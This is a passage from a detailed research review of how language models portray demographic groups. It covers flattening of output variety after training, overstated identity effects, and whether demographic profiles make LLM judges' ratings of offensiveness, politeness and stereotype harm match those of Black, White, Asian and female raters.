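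*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compares five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training (which the paper calls alignment). In one task, 150 simulated people each chose a colour twice for each of 199 words. The researchers compared how much one person's two choices differed with how much different people's choices differed. People with views of their own should differ more from others than from themselves. Human participants scored 15.82 on this measure, and no model scored close to that.

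The aligned models generally scored lower than their non-aligned counterparts, but the average reduction in the regression was 0.495, which is small compared with 15.82 if both numbers are in the same units. In a second task, the simulated people judged which animals or politicians were more alike, and the researchers estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. Among real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered it by 0.079 in the models, and only a few non-aligned models reached the human level. So preference training contributes to flattening, but even without it, most of these models were less varied than people.

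In the second task, two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people did, but their answers rarely formed distinct groups with different concepts. Much of the variation was therefore noise. A judge's ratings could likewise vary as much as a group of women's without reproducing any of the views behind the women's ratings.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) helps explain where the rest of the variety is lost. The researchers followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, through several courses of training. On 15 tasks, they measured how much the answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

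| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses cross-entropy, removed the most variety, but the data are evidence against the original explanation. The Think version learned from the outputs of just two other models. The Instruct version started from the flattened Think version, trained on answers from more sources, and typically regained 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Versions trained on a broader range of examples had more variety, as one would expect if a model is matching its data.

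The study is limited as evidence about demographic profiles because it gave the models no profiles and compared them with their base model rather than with people. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers to mathematics problems, and losing those is harmless. But one of the Think version's largest losses, 78%, was on PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics where people hold different values.

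Wang and colleagues could not separate these causes, because all four of their models had been through some further training. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was flat even though its training data left out refusals and moralising, so safety training can't be the only cause either. Occhipinti and colleagues found higher spread in base models, which fits the same account. Together, the evidence suggests that the choice of training data and the reward stage are more likely causes than the loss function. Flattening will probably persist in newer models while developers train them in this way, but it is not mathematically inevitable.

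### Which personas are flattest

An average level of flattening can hide differences between groups. Lutz and colleagues asked five open models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Descriptions by non-binary personas varied least, and those by men were among the most varied. Among racial groups, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas did worst. The study compared personas only with one another, not with self-descriptions from people, so it can't show how varied each group's descriptions should have been.

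In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States to describe themselves, their average day, their values and so on, and put the same six questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The table compares the variety of answers when the prompt specified only the persona's race.

| Race | Models | People | Models as a share of people |
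|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 88% |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 74% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 | 60% |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 58% |

People's answers were about equally varied in every racial group, so the differences in the middle column come from the models. The exact percentages need some caution. The published formula is an average that can't be much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores must include further scaling that the paper doesn't explain. The ranking should still hold if the scaling was the same for every group. Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompt raised the models' score from 1.621 to 1.713, closing about a third of the overall gap to people, who scored 1.910.

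As in the study by Lutz and colleagues, the models wrote more varied answers for groups that American writing tends to treat as the default. Misportrayal and flattening need separate tests, because the White persona was the most misportrayed on the contingent question in 2023 but the least flattened race in the newer study. The newer study compared models only with members of each group, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Gemini still sound like outsiders.

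The wording of the profile also matters. In the experiments by Lutz and colleagues, surnames and the mock-interview format generally produced more varied self-descriptions than direct labels did, with fewer words that set a group apart from White or male personas. When English prompts directly labelled the persona as Hispanic, up to 10.5% of the texts were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. Using names or the interview format almost eliminated this. However, some models treated surnames that are common among Black Americans as French and placed the person in Paris.

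On survey questions, where a model chooses among fixed options much as a judge does, the interview format brought the best model's answers modestly closer to those of real groups. That model, OLMo 2 7B, was one of the two smallest. Its answers were most accurate for Black personas and least accurate for White ones, so the groups with the flattest self-descriptions need not have the least accurate survey answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. Llama 70B was good at finding the majority's answer, but in 88% of cases it put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single option. A judge like that could report a group's most common label correctly and still make its members look unanimous.

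### Identity as an explanation

Essentialising is harder to measure than misportrayal or flattening because it depends partly on what the person writing the prompt assumes. Anyone who asks a model to answer "as an Asian person" assumes that being Asian affects the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether users need that assumption when they only want a wide range of responses.

For each set of personas, a model gave 99 answers, 33 for each of three identities. Some sets used race, gender, age or disability. Others used star signs, political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, or random personas with details such as a cat named George. The researchers estimated how many distinct answers each set contained. For every model, at least one alternative produced answers at least as varied as those from the demographic identities. Random personas usually produced the most varied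 answers, and star signs and personality types did well with Wizard Vicuna. Prompts without a persona generally produced the least varied answers.

Random personas had an advantage on one measure because the models repeated details from the prompt. The star sign result is more informative, because nobody thinks Geminis and Capricorns have different views on chatbots in therapy. Much of the extra variety therefore probably comes from changing the prompt in any way. Similarly, Murthy and colleagues found that putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before the question, even with its words scrambled, increased variety more than a profile with race, gender, home town, age and occupation did. So if a judge's ratings change when it receives a demographic profile, that alone doesn't show that the change has anything to do with the group.

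This test shows that users can get variety without relying on race or gender, but not that models essentialise. Studies that measure how strongly identity determines a model's answers provide better evidence. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the profiles of real survey respondents, then calculated how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

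Those are the most extreme cases, and they concern politics, not race or gender. Across all the traits and questions tested in the US survey, the models' median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. Race accounts for roughly 1% of the variation between raters in Sap and colleagues' study of anti-Black posts, so even an excess of 3 points would make race look several times as important as it is.

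Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening. It is the opposite of making groups too similar to each other, but Wang and colleagues measured a different kind of flattening, which makes the members of each group too similar. This second kind is enough to produce Chen and colleagues' result, because identity explains a larger share of the variation when members of the same group differ less. Suppose the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so that identity explains 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the variation. If a model gets every group's average right but halves the standard deviation within each group, the variance within groups falls to 2.25, and identity explains 1/3.25 = 31%.

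The models probably did exaggerate the averages too. In a separate analysis, the models' answers showed gaps between groups two to four times as large as people's answers did, measured by the share of each group at the high end of a scale. But *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often give very similar answers for groups whose human members differ substantially, on tasks that include political opinions and the appeal of websites. So a demographic profile may change a model's answers too much on one question and too little on another, and developers have to check for both.

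Models' word choice is a further sign of essentialising. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) were typical of the models' personas of racial minorities, while real people of every race mostly wrote about work, family and everyday life. Race remained prominent even when the profile included job and relationship status.

### The missing result on judging tasks

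Almost all of this evidence concerns opinions, experiences and self-descriptions. The toxicity question was the task closest to judging, and Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on it or on the other subjective task. They conclude that replacing people with models is likely to do less harm on these two tasks, and may be acceptable for some purposes, such as labelling a dataset that would be too expensive to label by hand.

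The null result is easy to explain, because members and outsiders also differed least on these tasks. If White participants imitating Black participants write much the same thing about a post as Black participants do, a model can't be noticeably closer to one set of answers than to the other. This kind of misportrayal requires a difference between the two groups' answers, which is small or absent on many rating tasks. The result is therefore reassuring about posts on which people of different races agree, but it provides little evidence about contested ones.

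Flattening did appear on these tasks, as on all the others. This is a more direct problem for LLM judges, because a judge that gives nearly the same answer every time hides the disagreement among raters of the same race and gender.

The evidence on judging is also very thin. For race, it consists of three posts from Sap and colleagues' study: one with swearwords, one in African American English, and one implying that Black people get government benefits because of their race. Only the third is the kind of content on which Black and White raters have differed most clearly. The average gap there was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which 100 explanations per group could easily fail to reveal. For gender, there is no evidence on judging, because participants rewrote gloomy posts in a positive tone and did not rate anything.

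## Whose judgements a model gives, with and without a demographic profile

Wang and colleagues tested judging on only three posts. Other researchers have compared models' ratings of thousands of texts with those of White, Black and Asian people and of men and women. Most of these studies find that the models' ratings match those of White raters somewhat better than those of Black raters, and match men's and women's ratings about equally well. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt doesn't reliably improve the match, and often worsens it for Black raters.

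Occhipinti and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of eleven models, and the instruction-tuned version of a twelfth. They rated 7,210 texts: Reddit comments for offensiveness, work emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy. The researchers compared the results with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, using the similarity score, on which 1 is a perfect match. The study doesn't cover Hispanic or non-binary people because the data contained too few raters from either group for a usable distribution.

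### Judges without a profile

Without a demographic profile, base models scored 0.089 higher when compared with White raters than with Black raters, and instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher. Moving 36% of the judge's probability one step further from the Black raters' answers would produce a gap of 0.089, and moving 19% would produce a gap of 0.047. Every model also matched college-educated raters better than those with a high-school education. The average gap between men and women was below 0.01.

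Much of the base models' gap comes from the number of people who rated each text. Most texts have several White raters but often only one Black or Asian rater. Suppose one person chose A and another chose C, and a judge spreads its probability evenly over the five options. The judge scores 0.5 against the first person and 0.7 against the second, or 0.6 on average. Against the two people combined into one distribution, the same judge scores 0.75, so groups with more raters per text have an advantage. A judge that puts all its probability on one option gives larger groups no advantage, because its distance from a group is the average of its distances from the members. Base models spread their probability much more evenly, so the number of raters distorts their scores more.

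Occhipinti and colleagues removed this distortion by keeping one random rating per group for each text and averaging the results of 20 such draws. Most of the base models' gap disappeared, and in a few models it reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gap also shrank, so 0.047 overstates it, but every one of these models still matched White raters better than Black raters.

The same problem affects an earlier test on the same comments and emails. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how far nine models' ratings were from each group's average rating. On politeness, all nine were further from Black and Asian raters than from White raters. On offensiveness, six were significantly further from Black raters than from White raters, by up to 0.32 points on the five-point scale, and one was closer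 to Black raters.

These gaps may reflect the number of raters more than any bias. Suppose a judge always returned each group's true average, and individual ratings varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's average error would be about 0.33 points against the mean of six White raters and 0.80 points against a single Black rater, a gap of 0.47 points without any bias. If the judge also made errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap would still be 0.27 points, at least as large as Sun and colleagues found for nearly every model.

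*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings with those of individual people. Its regression gave every rater and every text a separate baseline. On offensiveness, the two models' ratings were 0.22 and 0.19 points further from Black raters' than from White raters'. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15 points. Gender made no significant difference. Age mattered more than race on offensiveness. The distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points between raters aged 25 and 65. Together, all the recorded traits explained little of the distance between the models' ratings and people's.

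*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B on five datasets, with about 220,000 ratings of offensive or hateful language, to see whether demographic gaps recur across datasets. In every dataset, all three models correlated less with Black raters than with White raters. No other demographic gap was as consistent. The models matched women slightly better than men in four datasets, but matched men better in the fifth.

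Where raters live may also matter. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with groups of raters defined by age, gender and world region. In most of its comparisons, the models matched women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania best and men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa worst. These two groups differ in all three traits, so the result doesn't show which trait is responsible.

### Difficult texts and sensitive raters

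Alipour and colleagues also looked for other causes of these gaps. They used a regression to predict whether a model would give a text exactly the same label as a particular rater did. Race, gender and the choice of dataset explained very little: the regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, on a scale where 0 means that the predictors add nothing. The researchers then added four more predictors:

- the text's difficulty, meaning how evenly its raters' labels spread over the options
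- the rater's sensitivity, meaning how offensive the rater found the text compared with its other raters
- how close the rater's label was to the average of the rater's own racial or gender group
- the label itself

The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. Models agreed with raters much less often on difficult texts, and they agreed more often with sensitive raters.

So a rater's race poorly predicts whether a model will agree with that rater, which is expected when members of the same group disagree so much. But these results don't account for the racial gap. Difficult texts lower agreement for any judge that gives one label per text. If raters split evenly over three labels, the judge can match only a third of them, whatever their race. Difficulty could produce a racial gap only if Black raters received difficult texts more often.

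The gap for Black raters grew when a second regression held constant raters' sensitivity, meaning how offensive they tend to find posts. If a model would otherwise match a White rater 60% of the time, the first regression implies about 58% for a Black rater and the second about 57%. The gap grew even though holding sensitivity constant probably hides part of the difference between the groups, since Black raters who find the same posts more offensive are counted as more sensitive.

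In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached the more reassuring conclusion that underrepresentation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, with three wordings of the prompt, and tested whether a human rater's race, gender or education predicted agreement with the models. Disagreement among the human raters was by far the strongest predictor. The estimated probability of a model agreeing with one group over another ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the favoured group varied between datasets.

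They are probably right that the gaps are small, since Alipour and colleagues also found a gap of only a few percentage points. But their test compared White raters with everyone else, so it could easily miss a gap that affects Black raters in particular. In POPQUORN, the source of the comments and emails, Black raters found the comments more offensive than White raters did, while Hispanic raters found them less offensive by about the same amount, so combining the two groups can cancel both differences.

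The claim that the favoured group varies is also weaker for race than it sounds, because only three of the four datasets record race. In the two from POPQUORN, the models tended to agree more with White raters. In the third, which has raters from more than 80 countries, the models agreed more with non-White raters. Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation in that dataset was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. The small number of Black raters probably explains part of their lower figure, but a single non-White category would still hide the difference between Asian and Black raters.

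### Ratings with a profile

In Occhipinti and colleagues' test, adding a demographic profile improved the base models' match to every group, by 0.014 on average. The instruction-tuned models' match barely changed on average, because it improved for White people and men but worsened for women, Asian people and Black people.

The match worsened most for Black raters, by 0.033 over the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it worsened by 0.087 on offensiveness, equivalent to moving more than a third of the judge's probability one step in the wrong direction. None of these profiles worsened the match on politeness.

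Only the losses persisted when the researchers changed the wording. In the mock-interview format, which had generally worked better than direct labels for self-descriptions, the effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men.

Sun and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows how many had a significantly smaller error against a group's judgements when the prompt named that group, and how many had a significantly larger one.

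| Profile | Offensiveness: smaller error | Offensiveness: larger error | Politeness: smaller error | Politeness: larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Man | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On offensiveness, naming White people in the prompt helped eight of the nine models, while naming Black people helped three and harmed three (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B), which are among the newest in the study. GPT-3.5 had the largest gain for Black raters, but it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt named Black people, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. Its gain therefore probably describes only the other 29%.

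Sun and colleagues' results conflict with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. Naming Asian people mostly helped on offensiveness, but on politeness most of the significant changes were for the worse. The two studies used different models and wordings. Sun and colleagues asked how offensive "a White person" would think a text is, which is closer to perspective-taking than to answering as that person.

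A profile could also include more than race and gender. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When profiles helped, they usually worked best with one to three traits, and a profile with every trait was never the best. Part of this pattern could be luck. Eight traits allow 255 profiles, only one of which contains all eight, so the shorter profiles had many more chances to score well.

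On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, race was the only trait that helped any model, raising Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256. Adding each rater's race can raise overall agreement on offensiveness even though it worsened the match to Black raters on the same comments, because about three quarters of the ratings come from White people, and a White profile usually helps on this task.

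*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* found that demographic profiles had limited, inconsistent and sometimes negative effects on how well models labelled tweets for sexism.

Schäfer and colleagues also tried placebo profiles, which listed a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoys. The placebos changed the ratings by about as much as demographic profiles did, and sometimes by more, especially on offensiveness. No particular star sign or house number had a notable effect, so the researchers conclude that demographic profiles affect ratings more systematically.

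For race, the evidence for that conclusion is weak. Profiles of Black raters changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.22 points on average, compared with 0.18 for profiles of White raters. For Claude, the figures were 0.15 and 0.16. Each profile also included gender, age, occupation and education, so race may not have caused even the small difference in GPT-4o's ratings.

### Real differences and the shifts that profiles cause

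If a profile worked perfectly, it would move a judge's average rating by as much as the group's average differs from that of raters in general. The table compares the judge's shift with the group's difference in the data from Occhipinti and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real difference from all raters | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
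| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, White | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but a Black rater's profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by about one and a half times the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but an Asian rater's profile made the models rate them as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves a judge's ratings towards a stereotype of the group.

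The result for women supports this conclusion well, because there was hardly any real difference to reproduce. The result for Black raters is weaker evidence, because the real difference of 0.052 comes from only a few dozen of them. If the personal averages of 30 raters had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their mean would be nearly 0.03, so a true difference of 0.08 would not be surprising.

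The poorer match to Black raters can also be explained without a stereotype, because the judges already rated the comments as more offensive than people did when given no profile. People's ratings in this dataset average about 0.22, which puts the average for Black raters at about 0.27. If a judge given no profile averaged 0.35, for example, it would already be above both.

| | Judge's average | Black raters' average | Distance |
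|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Profile with the correct shift | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Profile with the observed shift | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

An accurate shift would also have made this judge less similar to Black raters. That shift accounts for about two thirds of the lost similarity, and the exaggeration accounts for the rest. When a judge's whole distribution lies on the harsh side of a group's distribution, the similarity score falls by as much as the judge's average rises. The reported figures fit this closely. The Black profile raised the average by 0.080 and lowered the score by 0.074, and the woman's profile raised the average by 0.039 and lowered the score by 0.035.

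The more a judge's offensiveness ratings rose, the worse its match with people's ratings tended to become (correlation −0.93). For politeness, the correlation was +0.75 because the judges started too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, and almost any increase improved the match. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A change in match therefore doesn't show whether a profile captured the group's view.

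Comparing two profiles is more informative, because it removes any shift they share. The next table subtracts the White profile's shift from those of the Black and Asian profiles, and the man's shift from the woman's.

| Comparison | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
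| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

Profiles look better by this measure, but still unreliable. On offensiveness, base models reproduced the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly, and instruction-tuned models did nearly as well on intimacy. The wrong shift for Asian raters on politeness also largely disappears, because every racial profile raised the politeness ratings, but the Asian profile raised them less than the White one did, and the gap between the two was about right.

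Instruction-tuned models still predicted higher offensiveness ratings from women than from men, although real women and men hardly differed. Both kinds of model also predicted that Black raters would find the emails less polite than White raters would, but Black raters actually found them more polite. These errors are more likely to reflect stereotypes than the drop in the match to Black raters' offensiveness ratings. A developer should correct a judge's general harshness before deciding whether a profile works.

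### Instruction tuning as a suspected cause

Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, because the effects appear only after tuning. In the 11 models with both versions, the base version improved for every group, while the instruction-tuned version lost accuracy for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The base models' gain doesn't come only from their spread-out predictions, since the average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032 when the researchers counted only whether a judge's most probable option was the group's most frequent one.

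But base models did not generally represent the groups better. Without a profile, both base and instruction-tuned models rated offensiveness higher than people did. Adding a profile lowered the base models' ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but mostly raised those of the instruction-tuned models. When profiles were compared, base models were more accurate than instruction-tuned models on the gap between Black and White raters for offensiveness, but less accurate on the same gap for intimacy. Instruction tuning may have changed how the models respond to any profile more than it changed what they have learned about each group.

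The comparison also can't show which stage of training matters. Instruction tuning usually has several stages, and the study compares the models only before and after all of them. The prompts also differed in format, with chat for the instruction-tuned models and plain text for the base models. Researchers could repeat the test after each stage using the intermediate versions of OLMo 3, one of the models in the study.

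For these three tasks, an instruction-tuned judge with no profile is a better default than a base model. Without a profile, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher on average than the base models, far more than the base models gained from profiles.

Larger models judge the texts better for everyone, but a demographic profile doesn't make them better at showing how groups differ. Among the instruction-tuned models, size had a correlation of 0.85 with how closely they matched human raters. Across all 23 models, size had a correlation of only 0.016 with how much a profile helped.

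### Answering as a member and predicting members' answers

A model's labels should also differ between profiles about as often as the real groups' labels do. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested this with comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that people had labelled as hate speech or not. They compared the majority labels of two groups of people, and compared each model's labels under the two matching profiles. The table shows the kappas.

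| Groups | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |

Llama and Qwen greatly overstated how much the groups disagree. Nemo came close to the human figures, and Piot and Parapar suggest that it may be the best calibrated of these options. But when Nemo was given a profile, its labels had almost no relation to people's. For the four race and gender profiles, its kappa with the majority of all raters was between −0.05 and −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

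When Nemo was given profiles of men and women, its answers for the two groups agreed with each other about as often as real men and women do, but they agreed with neither real men nor real women. Without a profile, Nemo agreed with the human majority at kappas of 0.53 to 0.71, though on a different selection of comments. Such a large drop suggests that the profile disrupted the model's answers or that the experiment had a technical fault.

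The second test concerned comments that attack the rater's own group. When comments targeted Black people, the kappa between Black raters and everyone else rose from 0.473 to 0.669. The kappa between women and everyone else fell from 0.526 to 0.370 when comments targeted women. Llama reproduced part of the rise for Black raters but not the fall for women, and Nemo and Qwen reproduced neither.

Piot and Parapar call this effect in-group sensitivity, but it measures how much the group agrees with outsiders, not how hateful the group finds the comments. The result is therefore compatible with Sap and colleagues' finding that Black raters gave anti-Black posts higher offensiveness ratings. Black and White people can agree on which posts are hateful even if Black people find them more offensive.

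In the third test, the prompt gave the model one identity and asked it to predict another group's view, for example whether women would consider a comment hate speech. Llama's kappa with Black raters rose from 0.168 when it answered as a White person to 0.466 when it predicted Black people's answers. The new question mostly made Llama better at judging hate speech in general rather than at predicting Black raters in particular, since its kappa with the majority of all raters rose almost as much, from 0.145 to 0.430.

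The predictions for different groups also became too similar. Those for men and women agreed with a kappa of 0.861, compared with 0.649 between the judgements of actual men and women. Piot and Parapar warn that such a high figure may mean the model understates real differences between groups. Neither Nemo nor Qwen improved consistently.

### Tests of current frontier models

Few studies have tested current frontier models, and none of the rating studies above did. The commercial models in those studies are from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, and the largest open models have 70 billion parameters. Newer models may have different default perspectives and may respond differently to a profile.

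The closest recent evidence concerns opinion surveys. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how groups in European surveys answered. In 382 cases, a group's answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. The models got the direction of the difference right in 79 to 83% of these cases, counting an estimate equal to the national figure as half right. A statistical model based on demographics reached 77%.

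That is much better than the 5 out of 11 correct directions on politeness, but the Claude models had a different task: they stated percentages for whole groups instead of rating texts as a member of one. Their most common error was to give exactly the national figure, which they did for 14 to 20% of the groups. They therefore missed real differences, whereas the older judges had often exaggerated or invented them. Whether the Claude models would also miss differences when rating offensive comments as a Black woman is unknown, so a developer who plans to use them that way should first test them against Black women's ratings.

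## Judging how a text or image portrays a group

Developers also use LLM judges to assess portrayals, such as whether a story stereotypes women, whether an invented person is believable, or which races and genders appear in a set of generated images. The obvious way to check a judge that answers as a Black woman is to compare its answers with those of Black women. But a judge's rating of whether a story demeans Black women could be compared with the ratings of Black women, readers in general, or a trained rater who follows a written rule.

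A written rule works best for narrow questions, such as which group a sentence insults. Older models sometimes got even these wrong. In *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024), a GPT model extracting stereotypes from people's survey answers returned the opposite of what the person had written in a significant number of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with a human rater 98.8% of the time on which group an answer favours, which suggests that newer models read such material much better. The choice of reference matters more for broader questions, such as whether a stereotype is harmful.

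### A mostly White panel

For *StereoTales*, 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. The researchers found 1,580 unusually common associations in the stories, such as between women and administrative jobs and between Jewish people and finance. The same models and 247 people in the UK then rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.62.

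On a five-point scale, the models rated stereotypes about gender 0.12 points more harmful than people did. The models rated stereotypes about some other traits, including religion, age, income and immigration status, 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did. The researchers found this pattern in models from different companies after adjusting for how harshly each model rated overall.

But 89.9% of the human raters were White. The researchers deliberately chose a uniform panel because they expected groups with opposing views to give polarised ratings that would weaken the signal. A developer who wants to know whether the people portrayed object to a story needs those opposing ratings. Each association had about eight raters, so if the researchers assigned raters at random, roughly 43% of the associations had only White raters. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may have missed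 some harms, especially in languages other than English. The correlation of 0.62 therefore measures agreement with a mostly White British public.

### Models' stereotypes of 50 groups

Khan and colleagues tested whether models could replace people in research on stereotypes. They had 193 people and five open models rate 50 groups defined by combinations of traits. Compared with the people, the models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively and privileged groups, such as White, cisgender, heterosexual men, more positively.

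The researchers measured the gap between the models' ratings and people's with the Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance). On average, the gap was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which comes from differences between traits within the human ratings. Comparing two random halves of the human raters would show more directly how much of the gap is due to chance.

Khan and colleagues also introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares how closely a model matches human responses for different subgroups. Equal fidelity gives a ratio of 1, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a disparity. For example, if a model's ratings were a distance of 0.45 from people's for one subgroup and 0.60 for another, dividing the smaller distance by the larger would give 0.75, which is a disparity. US hiring guidelines use the same threshold, and regulators generally treat a group's selection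 rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

All five models fell below 0.8 for race, disability, nationality, language and socio-economic status. Gender is not among the traits for which every model failed. A model that is equally wrong about every group scores 1, so developers need the distances as well as the ratio to judge whether a model is accurate.

Most of the people who rated transgender women were probably not transgender women, so the study measures how closely models match what people in general say about a group. Some raters may also have softened their answers, in which case the models' ratings might be closer to people's actual prejudices than to the ones they admit. Even then, the models would be poor substitutes for survey participants, and their negativity could affect their verdicts as judges. For example, a model that rates Black women more negatively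 than people do might not flag a story that demeans them.

### Stated values and convincing personas

Judging whether a persona is convincing is harder than judging whether it expresses the right opinion. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as typical members of 98 subgroups in Singapore, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. A judge, Mistral Small 3.1, compared each model's free-text answers with GPT-4.1's. It decided which answer better matched the subgroup's most common survey response, which had the more authentic tone and reasoning, and which was better overall.

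Three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years made 100 of the same comparisons. The table shows average agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives half credit when one rater chooses a winner and the other declares a tie.

| Criterion | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| Convincing persona | 0.318 | 0.388 |
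| Overall winner | 0.568 | 0.552 |

The judge can check stated values against survey answers, but it has no such reference for deciding whether a persona is convincing. People also agreed much less on this criterion, so the low figure of 0.318 doesn't show that the judge was much worse than another person would have been. With 100 comparisons, the difference between 0.318 and 0.388 could easily be chance. Still, the judge's persona scores are too unreliable to support conclusions about small changes. For example, after further training on survey answers, the models won 0.6 percentage points fewer persona comparisons, which Tan and colleagues rightly treat as inconclusive.

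The three people also couldn't judge most of the personas from their own experience. One person can belong to at most ten of the subgroups: one each for sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and one for each of the six pairs of these traits. So three people can belong to at most 30 of the 98. For the rest, they had to compare the persona with their own idea of the group. If that idea is a stereotype, a stereotyped persona will seem more authentic to them, and a judge that agrees with them will favor personas that misportray the group.

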